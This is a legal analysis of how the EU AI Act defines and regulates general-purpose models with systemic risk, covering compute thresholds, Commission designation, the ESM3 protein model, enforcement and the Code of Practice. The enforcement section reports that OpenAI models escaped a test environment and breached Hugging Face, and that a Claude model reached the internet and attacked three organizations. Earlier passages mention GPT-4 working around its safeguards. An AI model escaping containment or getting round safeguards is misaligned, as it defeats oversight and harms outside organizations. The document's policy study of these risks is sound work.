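Hacker and colleagues describe three ways to read the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Under the narrowest, a whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks or bioterrorism, must be absent from less advanced models, so almost no risk would qualify. Kutterer reviewed the risks that OpenAI listed when it released GPT-4, which ranged from false statements and bias to weapons proliferation and overreliance. Most had already appeared in smaller predecessors. The one newly observed risk came from connecting GPT-4 to other systems, which let it find dangerous alternatives to things its safeguards blocked.

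The category reading would also make much of Recital 110 pointless. The recital's examples of systemic risk include discrimination, the spread of falsehoods and invasion of privacy. Older models can cause all three, so none would count as a systemic risk under this reading.

Under a more gradual reading, a risk can be specific to new models even if older ones pose the same kind of danger, as long as its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher with the new models. Suppose an amateur trying to make a toxin has a 1 percent chance of success with an older model and a 10 percent chance with a new one, while fraudsters could use either model to commit 100,000 thefts a year. The toxin risk would be specific to the new model because it is ten times as high, but the fraud risk would not be, even if fraud did more damage in total.

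The broadest reading requires only that the most advanced models have the capability, even if other models have it too. Writing text and generating images would then be enough, and large-scale discrimination or false information could count as systemic risks.

Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be more open, but they conclude that the comparison of levels prevails. It fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. They argue against the broadest reading because the EU Code of Practice describes the relevant capabilities narrowly, with examples such as offensive hacking, and the Commission's guidelines distinguish high-impact capabilities from generic ones. Article 51 also connects high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense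 if an ordinary ability to write text were enough.

Article 51 provides the strongest of these arguments, since the code is voluntary and guidelines do not bind the courts. Ordinary usage supports the same conclusion, because people do not normally call a feature "specific to" one group when everyone outside the group has it too. The drafting history also supports it, because if legislators worried about outputs that nobody yet understood, they were probably not thinking of everything a chatbot writes.

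Still, the level reading leaves the threshold unclear. Hacker and colleagues require a "significant marginal risk increase" but give no figure, and whether an increase is significant depends on which older model is the baseline. If each generation raised a danger by a fifth over the previous one, each step might look insignificant, although four steps would double the danger. A regulator could avoid this by comparing new models with ones from several years earlier, but Article 3 doesn't require this comparison.

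Recital 110 creates a further difficulty by linking risk to reach as well as capabilities. If a new model makes biased decisions as often as an older one but has ten times as many users, the expected harm is ten times as great. The risk is clearly higher, but the extra risk may not be specific to the model's *capabilities*. A provider could attribute it to good marketing. A regulator could answer that people chose the model because it was more capable, which is plausible but would be hard to prove in a particular case.

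### Two readings of "Union market"

The condition of a significant impact on the Union market is also open to dispute. A narrow reading covers only economic or commercial effects. Hacker and colleagues trace this reading to the Act's origins in product safety law and to its legal basis in Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114 lets the EU harmonize national laws so that the internal market works properly. The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to legislate on fundamental rights.

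The narrow reading would create gaps. A chatbot that misled many people about when to vote would harm democracy, but a regulator might struggle to show that it had affected trade.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the alternative reading, which treats the Union market as a legal order shaped by regulation, not just as buying and selling. Fundamental rights are among the rules of that order, so on this reading a mass violation of them damages the market itself. Article 1 supports this view because the Act aims to protect rights as well as improve the market. The Act's list of high-risk uses also supports it, since the list extends far beyond commercial transactions.

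The wording of Article 3(65) partly supports each side. It refers to an impact on the market "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights, among other things, so legislators evidently thought that harm to rights could produce a market impact. But if every such harm automatically counted as a market impact, the reference to the market would add nothing. Hacker and colleagues accept that the text is inconclusive and that a regulator has to show a market impact separately.

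The negotiating history supports the broader view. The definition originally referred to products, capital and services, and negotiators added rights in December 2023. However, they added the condition of a significant market impact in the same draft, so they presumably intended it to have some effect.

Article 114 itself does not require the narrow reading. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) cites Article 16 of the treaty, on personal data, as a second legal basis. As Hacker and colleagues observe, the Digital Services Act also rests on Article 114, and its rules on systemic risk have no market condition. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Its recitals justify the ban on grounds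 of dignity, autonomy and private life, but it cites only Article 114 as its legal basis. If the EU can use its power over the market to prohibit such a harm, it can also include such harms in its definition of systemic risk.

The two readings may often lead to the same result, because most mass violations of rights have some economic effect. People who cannot get work spend less, and companies lose customers when people don't trust their products. But some of these effects are harder for a regulator to prove than others, and the difficulty has little to do with how serious the violation is. Hacker and colleagues recommend that guidelines or a new recital confirm the broader reading, and that legislators eventually remove the market condition.

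### Older and smaller models

The most serious objection is to the restriction to advanced models. Hacker and colleagues call it a conceptual error, because a smaller or older model can also do severe damage that spreads at scale. They cite the use of image models well behind the most advanced ones to make fake nude pictures, and older AI in banking that keeps failing because of accumulated shortcuts in its software. Carey's *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) similarly argues that a model trained with relatively little compute could pose a systemic risk inside a critical service, while a larger one might pose none.

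Kutterer raised the problem before the final text was available. Known risks of smaller models can become systemic as more people come to depend on those models, and Kutterer saw no clear reason to exclude these risks. A bank regulator would find the exclusion strange, because an outdated payment system can still be large, closely connected to other firms and hard to replace.

Under this definition, a model can also lose its status while its risk stays the same, which Hacker and colleagues call the "moving target problem". Suppose 300 hospitals adopt one of the most advanced models to summarize patient records. Two years later, several newer models are much better, but the hospitals have not switched. An error in the old model would injure as many patients as before, but the model would no longer meet the definition because competitors had improved theirs. The definition is also hard to apply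 when progress slows and many models reach a similar level, since it is then unclear which of them are the "most advanced".

The problem is probably less serious in practice. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeded a fixed threshold, and an older model stays above that threshold when a better one appears. But Recital 111 calls for adjusting the threshold over time, and raising it could end the presumption for older models that people still use widely.

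Other parts of the law cover some of what the definition misses. The ban on sexual images made without consent applies to AI systems however advanced the underlying model is, and a company that uses an old model to screen job applicants must follow the rules for high-risk systems. But these rules apply only to listed uses. Carey calls this a "blind spot" because a general-purpose system outside the high-risk categories is subject mainly to transparency duties, even though the harm occurs when people use the system.

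### What the case for a narrow scope justifies

There is a good case for placing the extra duties on a small number of models. Companies need to know in advance whether the duties apply to them, and a clear limit lets them check. Testing a model for rare and severe dangers is expensive, so applying the same rules to everyone could drive small firms out of the market. Regulators have limited staff, and it makes sense to direct them first to new models, whose dangers nobody has had time to observe. Kutterer adds that the rules target few companies but benefit everyone who builds on those companies' models.

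Hacker and colleagues accept that these are legitimate reasons for limiting who has the extra duties. However, they object that the Act confuses this choice with a claim about where systemic risk can arise. The reasons support a limit on coverage without requiring a definition under which older models cannot pose systemic risk.

Legal certainty is the weakest argument for the definition. Carey calls the account of high-impact capabilities recursive, because it measures models against other models, and argues that the Act's approach undermines certainty. Kutterer finds the definitions tautological and expects them to encourage providers to contest their classification. A company can compare its training compute with a published threshold, but it can be much less sure whether a risk is "specific" or whether harm to rights counts as an impact on the market. Any certainty the Act offers comes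 from that threshold, which would work just as well with a broader definition.

The definition is also a poor way to spare small firms because it doesn't take company size into account. A start-up with a leading model falls within it, while a large company with an older, widely used model may not. An exemption based on size would target small firms more accurately, but they can cause serious harm too. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* argues that even their models can end up in high-risk uses. The think tank proposes requiring every provider of a foundation model to identify risks, test and keep records, with less rigorous testing for models that are not systemic.

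The argument about new dangers is stronger. Regulators have had years to watch how older models fail, while a model with unfamiliar abilities could cause a disaster without warning. This is a reason to examine new models first, but it doesn't make a known danger less systemic. A coverage rule based on release date or test results could set the same priority. Hacker and colleagues suggest both criteria, along with compute and company size, as limits that the Act could state openly.

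The confusion matters because the definition also affects what providers have to do. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate *systemic risks*, so Article 3(65) determines which dangers it must examine. Suppose a company has one of the most advanced models, with hundreds of millions of users, and the model discriminates exactly as much as its predecessors did. On the level reading, the company could argue that this discrimination is not a systemic risk, so Article 55 does not require it to address it. Excluding the discrimination would save the company some work but would not protect small firms, because the company is large and already regulated and supervised.

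The definition may matter more for what the duties require than for which models they cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that the extra duties should apply only if a model has both high-impact capabilities and a real systemic risk. Otherwise, a model with near-perfect safeguards would qualify merely by being advanced. Under Recital 111, however, a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". If the recital is right, Article 51 already limits coverage to a small number of advanced models, and repeating that limit in Article 3(65) mostly narrows the harms their providers have to consider.

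Excluding risks that older models also pose is a strange way to shorten a provider's list of risks, because a harm that has persisted through several generations of models may be the one that most needs attention. Legislators can define a term however they need to, and the list has to end somewhere, but they could write a shorter list or set a minimum level of harm instead.

Legislators could have separated the two questions when they revised the Act in 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 3 to redefine "safety component" and to define small and mid-sized companies, and the new company definitions would make it easier to write an exemption based on size. It left Article 3(64) and 3(65) unchanged.

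## How the EU decides which models are covered

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties, in two ways. A model with high-impact capabilities qualifies automatically. Otherwise, the European Commission can decide that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to that standard. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged.

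In either case, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure.

### Counting to 10^25

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The count is cumulative, so fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller, more specialized dataset) adds to the total from the main training run.

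The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate the total computation used to train a model. One is to multiply the number of chips by the number of seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. One example in the guidelines uses a chip with a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. Ten thousand of these chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

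The other method suits many large language models and needs only two figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The guidelines cite a 2020 paper for the formula. The paper's lead author, Jared Kaplan, is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic.

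For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and another with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

- 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24
- 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The smaller model is below the EU's compute threshold, and the larger one used almost four times the compute needed to cross it. The compute estimate depends only on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so the smaller model would also cross the threshold if its developer used 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

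The guidelines accept estimates that are off by up to 30 percent. That margin makes no difference to either of these models, but a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 could have used 1.04 × 10^25.

Providers generally have to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it counts the computing used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. Later development by the same company counts as part of the same model, so the 70-billion-parameter model could cross the threshold after its release if the company kept training it.

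### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The deadline can fall before training has finished, or even started, because companies reserve computing power in advance and can estimate from their plans how much training will use. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider calculated it.

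In the same notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is still being trained, and recommends adding details such as the model's architecture, its data and the tools it will use. The provider succeeds only if its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the 10^25 threshold, so a provider would have a reasonable case if its model were just over the threshold and its test results were well behind those of the leading models.

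Good safeguards do not qualify a model for exemption, although Hacker and colleagues want them to count. The Commission reasons that the model still poses the risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. This reasoning has some merit, since safeguards can fail and a company exempt from the duties would have less reason to maintain them.

Submitting arguments does not suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

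The definition of high-impact capabilities gives no date for comparing a model with the most advanced ones, but the guidelines also address this. The Commission makes the comparison as of the time of notification. Article 52 provides for a provider to argue against classification only "with its notification", so a model that qualifies in 2026 doesn't obviously stop qualifying in 2028 just because its competitors have improved. This would make the moving target problem less serious for the 300 hospitals that still use an overtaken model than the definition alone suggests.

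### Designation by the Commission

The second route lets the Commission designate a model that is below the compute threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. Under Article 52, the Commission "may" designate a model after an alert but does not have to.

The Commission bases its decision on the criteria in Annex XIII. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, mentions the number of parameters, the size of the data set, training compute and the kinds of input and output. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act adds the quality of the data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The recital calls for an overall assessment, so a model does not need to meet every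 criterion.

The number of users thus matters here, even though negotiators had dropped reach as a separate route to classification. An older model that millions of people use could perhaps qualify through its "impact", which would partly answer the criticism that the Act ignores such models. But the impact has to be equivalent to what point (a) of Article 51 describes, which is only capabilities, and it is hard to say how large an impact is equivalent to a capability. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the annex remains tied to a definition that covers only the most advanced models.

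The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. The duties then apply from when the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine. If the Commission instead designates a model under Annex XIII, the duties start once it informs the provider.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess an Annex XIII designation six months after the decision, if it has objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

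### Compute as a proxy for capability

The main argument for a compute threshold is practical. A provider can estimate compute before it releases a model, whereas, according to Recital 111, people may understand the model's full range of capabilities better after release. Compute is also harder to dispute than a test score. It depends on how many chips ran and for how long, whereas a company can choose benchmarks on which its model looks weak or argue that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. Most small firms can also see at once that they are far below the threshold.

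A provider can determine its model's training compute more easily than anyone else can. Kaplan wrote in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude, Anthropic's family of models, had typically been too high. The Commission can request a company's records, but journalists and researchers usually have to guess.

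The guidelines call compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations at the end of 2023, when negotiators agreed on the Act, would have taken about 2.8 × 10^23 two years later.

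This does not by itself make the threshold invalid, because the Act's definition covers only the most advanced models, and a model that merely matches the best of 2023 is no longer one of them. It is a problem for fixed dangers, such as help with making a toxin, which stay the same when better models appear. A better measure of relative capability would not fix that problem, because the fault is in the definition.

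The threshold is meant to cover the most advanced models, so it would fail if one of them used less than 10^25 operations. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26, and that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. This suggests that the margin above the EU's threshold is smaller than many people had assumed, although Kaplan's figure is ten times the threshold and doesn't show that any of these models fell below it. A sixfold annual gain in efficiency would eliminate a tenfold margin in about 15 months if companies used the whole gain to reduce compute. They probably won't, because they can also use it to make better models, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

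Distillation also makes training compute a weaker proxy for a model's abilities. A developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "parent", and the student can learn abilities that would have taken far more compute to develop from scratch. Under the guidelines, the provider does not have to count the compute used to train the parent.

Suppose a company uses the 405-billion-parameter model to write 2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the 70-billion-parameter model's training data. Generating that text takes about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which the company must count toward the smaller model's total unless it makes the text public. With those operations included, the total is about 7.9 × 10^24, still below the 10^25 threshold. The company does not have to count the larger model's training, which would raise the total to about 4.6 × 10^25.

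The rule leaves out the parent model's compute because counting it would put even a tiny, weak student of a large model over the threshold. But the rule can wrongly exclude a student that is nearly as capable as its parent.

The total also excludes the computing a model does when people use it, since Recital 111 refers to activities "prior to deployment". Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, which often improves the answer. If the 70-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning rather than 1,000, it does roughly a hundred times as much computing for that answer, but its training total is still 6.3 × 10^24. A company can therefore make a product more capable without bringing the model closer to the threshold.

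According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that is nearly 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, so the compute used for a modification is a poor guide to how much more dangerous it makes the model.

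Hacker and colleagues share Carey's broader objection, that compute reveals nothing about where people use a model.

In principle, the law can cover a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations. Crossing that threshold only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, and a model that matches the most advanced ones has such capabilities however little compute its training took. But under the guidelines, only crossing a compute threshold currently triggers the duty to notify. The provider of a model below the threshold could therefore have the duties in Article 55 without having to tell the Commission that the model exists, and the Commission would have to find and designate it.

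### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Article 51 requires it to update the thresholds when necessary through delegated acts, which are rules that the Commission writes and the European Parliament and the Council can block. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

Article 51 gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to change the compute threshold. Better algorithms can be a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. More efficient hardware, however, can be a reason to raise it, because it makes large training runs cheaper, so more companies cross the threshold with models that are not especially advanced.

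Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a revision by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months. The European Commission's web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* (undated) describes the threshold as "currently under review". The consolidated text of July 27, 2026, still has 10^25.

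Raising the threshold could easily go too far. A threshold of 10^26, the figure in some US law, would remove the presumption for most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Keeping the threshold low and letting providers of weaker models rebut the presumption seems safer, though it means more paperwork for them and more work for the Commission. Using benchmarks would address the problem more directly but give companies more to dispute.

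### The protein model ESM3

Both routes in Article 51 apply only to general-purpose models, so they can cover ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, only if it counts as general-purpose. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, published in 2026, argues that ESM3's provider should have to assess and mitigate the risk that someone uses it to help make a biological weapon.

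The argument for covering ESM3 starts with the risk of a biological attack. The paper divides such an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier. These judgments are subjective and based on the model's documentation, not experiments. The paper also acknowledges research suggesting that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. Its case for regulation therefore depends partly on precaution.

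The legal argument for covering ESM3 relies on designation by the Commission, since the model's training compute is below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Annex XIII lists biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs or outputs, so legislators evidently had such models in mind. ESM3 is also among the leading models for protein design. On this view, the Commission could designate it as having capabilities equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

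It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers ESM3, because the Act requires "significant generality" without defining it, and all of ESM3's many uses are in biology. Recital 98 supports covering it, because it treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision at scale. The smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Recital 99 offers less support, since its typical examples are models that produce text, audio, images or video.

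The Commission's guidelines make it even harder to classify ESM3, a protein model, as general-purpose. They normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. ESM3 works with protein data rather than human language, and the guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or modeling the weather. The paper concludes that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way.

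Compute may be a second obstacle in the guidelines, although the paper makes the language test look like the only one. The paper reports that training the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, well above the 10^23 threshold. But it also reports that this version has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, for which the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. To reach 10^23, the developers would have had to run the small version through its data about 15 times.

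The paper mainly concerns the small version, which anyone can download. Users can reach the larger versions only through the company's service, which has safety filters. The version that is easiest to misuse is therefore probably the furthest from meeting the guidelines' test.

The guidelines are more flexible than the paper suggests. A model that fails the test can still count as general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission could decide, without revising the guidelines, that breadth within biology is enough. The provider might successfully challenge that reading in court.

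The paper proposes four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 now.
- It could revise the guidelines, either by dropping the language requirement or by recognizing generality within a single field.
- Legislators could amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if it isn't general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

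The paper calls designation the easiest short-term remedy and proposes combining it with new guidelines. Amending Article 51 would take longest but would address the underlying problem that a model can be dangerous without being versatile. Interpreting "generality" broadly enough to cover ESM3 might also bring in many harmless scientific models, whose providers would then have the same transparency and copyright duties as providers of any general-purpose model.

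### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, although it can protect trade secrets. Article 52 does not require it to publish the notifications themselves, so outsiders may have to infer a model's status from what they know of its size. Hacker and colleagues expect many large language models on the market to qualify.

The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require providers to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

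The Digital Omnibus gave more work to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. With some exceptions, the office is now the only supervisor of AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The amendments also require the EU to give the office adequate resources. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

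The first test of the new powers concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report the Commission's inquiry. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent both companies requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered issues such as "security, external evaluation and monitoring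 how models are used".

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organizations.

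It is unclear whether the Act applies to the two incidents, because it exempts research and both took place during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October.

Companies could argue that Article 55 does not apply to models they have not yet placed on the market, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

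The Commission could reply that, under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the main training run and providers must assess systemic risks from then on, including before release. The notification deadline can also fall before training ends. These rules would make little sense if the Act didn't apply to any model until its release. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the notification deadline is in Article 52 itself.

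Limiting the exemption to models that never reach the market could reconcile the two positions. The outcome would then depend on whether the companies had released the models involved or later did so. The Commission might also rely on its view that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it affects the rights of people in the Union. That may be one reason it asked whether the breaches had reached organizations in the EU.

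## The EU Code of Practice: from a definition to a list of risks

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models classified as having systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but it doesn't list the dangers to look for. Recital 110 gives examples, and providers must work out for themselves which of these are specific to advanced models, as the definition requires. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 partly settles the question by requiring every provider that signs its safety chapter to assess four "specified systemic risks": weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination, but the final version does not.

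### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nine of the experts were responsible for the safety and security chapter. Its chairs were the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

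Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by proving compliance another way. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Hacker and colleagues describe the benefit as a presumption of conformity, which is a little too strong, because Article 55 reserves that presumption for providers that follow harmonized European standards.

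A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties under the Act. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the research organization GovAI, points out that the Code also informs how the Commission judges non-signatories' methods. So the list of four risks probably matters even to companies that don't sign.

The Code had 26 early signatories on August 1, 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had also signed, but only the safety chapter. Many of the other signatories are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter affects far fewer companies than the list suggests. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the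 Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

The July 2025 text still appears to be current in December 2026. The European Commission's October 2026 study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, interprets the Code's Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and recommends what companies should do first. The drafters suggested a review about every two years, so the first would fall in mid-2027.

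### From five types of risk to a list of four

Appendix 1 of the safety chapter starts with broad categories and ends with the list. Appendix 1.1 turns the five interests in the Act's definition, which include fundamental rights, into five types of risk. It then gives examples that signatories have to draw on when they look for risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy, threats to free expression, concentration of power, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. Some, such as harm to the environment and to public mental health, go beyond those in Recital 110.

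Appendix 1.2 describes what makes a risk systemic. Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the Act's own conditions on high-impact capabilities, the Union market and the value chain. Six others are "contributing" characteristics:

- The risk increases with the model's capabilities or may emerge only in the most advanced models.
- It increases with the model's reach.
- It can materialize quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
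- It can trigger chain reactions or other systemic risks.
- The harm is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code does not weight these six characteristics or require a minimum number of them. It is odd that the first is only a contributing characteristic. If "specific" means that a risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models, the reading Hacker and colleagues think prevails, every risk that passes the essential test already has this first characteristic.

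Reach, chain reactions and irreversibility resemble three of the four dimensions that Hacker and colleagues drew from other fields. The Code has no counterpart to the fourth, collective harm, but it adds speed and asymmetry. These two describe an attack better than they describe discrimination or bad teaching, because those harms usually build up slowly and need no attacker.

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk. Fourteen are capabilities, or things a model can do, such as helping with weapons, evading human oversight and automating AI research. These include any capability that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". Ten are propensities, or things a model tends to do, such as resisting changes to its goals, inventing facts and showing discriminatory bias. Another thirteen concern the model's surroundings, including the number of its users,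 the tools it can use and how it interacts with other AI.

The division between capabilities and propensities could matter in a dispute, because the Act's definition refers only to capabilities. A provider could argue that bias isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, because it is a tendency that weak models also have. But the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, even though that also depends on what a model tends to do.

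Appendix 1.4 contains the four specified systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks arise when a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers to making a weapon.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offense covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model makes possible, for instance by finding and exploiting weaknesses in software automatically.
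- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting of large populations or important decision-makers.

A signatory has to treat these four risks as systemic without testing them against Appendix 1.2. This increases legal certainty, because a company can't avoid assessing bioweapons risk by arguing about the meaning of "Union market". Manipulation is the only one of the four whose description mentions fundamental rights, and it includes exploiting people because of protected characteristics such as race or disability. A model that wrongly rejects job applicants without manipulating anyone does not fit that description.

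The list applies only to models that the Act already classifies as having systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* observes that the appendix treats CBRN risks as central to systemic risk, yet the rules do not cover ESM3, a model for designing proteins.

### How a provider can identify other risks

The four specified risks are a minimum. Measure 2.1 also requires signatories to list other potentially systemic risks from the model, analyze the nature and sources of each, and decide which are systemic. They must take into account general research, incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. A signatory can complete this process and conclude that it has no risks to add.

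A provider can add a risk to fundamental rights through this open route, but the risk has to pass a test that doesn't apply to the specified risks. Suppose the provider of the model behind the tutoring products learns from school surveys that they explain fractions badly. It would put the problem on its initial list, because education is a fundamental right, and note that the harm grows with the number of schools. Then it would have to decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Older models probably explained fractions even worse, so the provider could drop the risk, no matter how many pupils it affected.

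Some of the Code's recitals support a broader reading. Signatories agree to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith where it is unclear, in light of the probability and severity of harm, and to consider current rates of adoption when they identify risks. A provider could hardly ignore a harm just because few people used the model this year. But the recitals also refer to the Act's definition of systemic risk, so they can't remove the requirement that the risk be specific to advanced capabilities.

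If a provider identifies a rights risk, it has to treat that risk much like a bioweapon risk. It must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and monitor the model after release. This is a lot of work, and the provider itself decides whether to take it on, much as a developer under Brazil's bill decides whether its own system has systemic risk.

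### How much risk a provider accepts

Under Measure 4.1, each signatory defines its own criteria for an acceptable risk and justifies them to the AI Office, as the Code sets no maximum level of risk. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other risks, a signatory can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Signatories must also add a safety margin, since tests can underestimate what a model can do and users can get around safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must not proceed until it has reduced them, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

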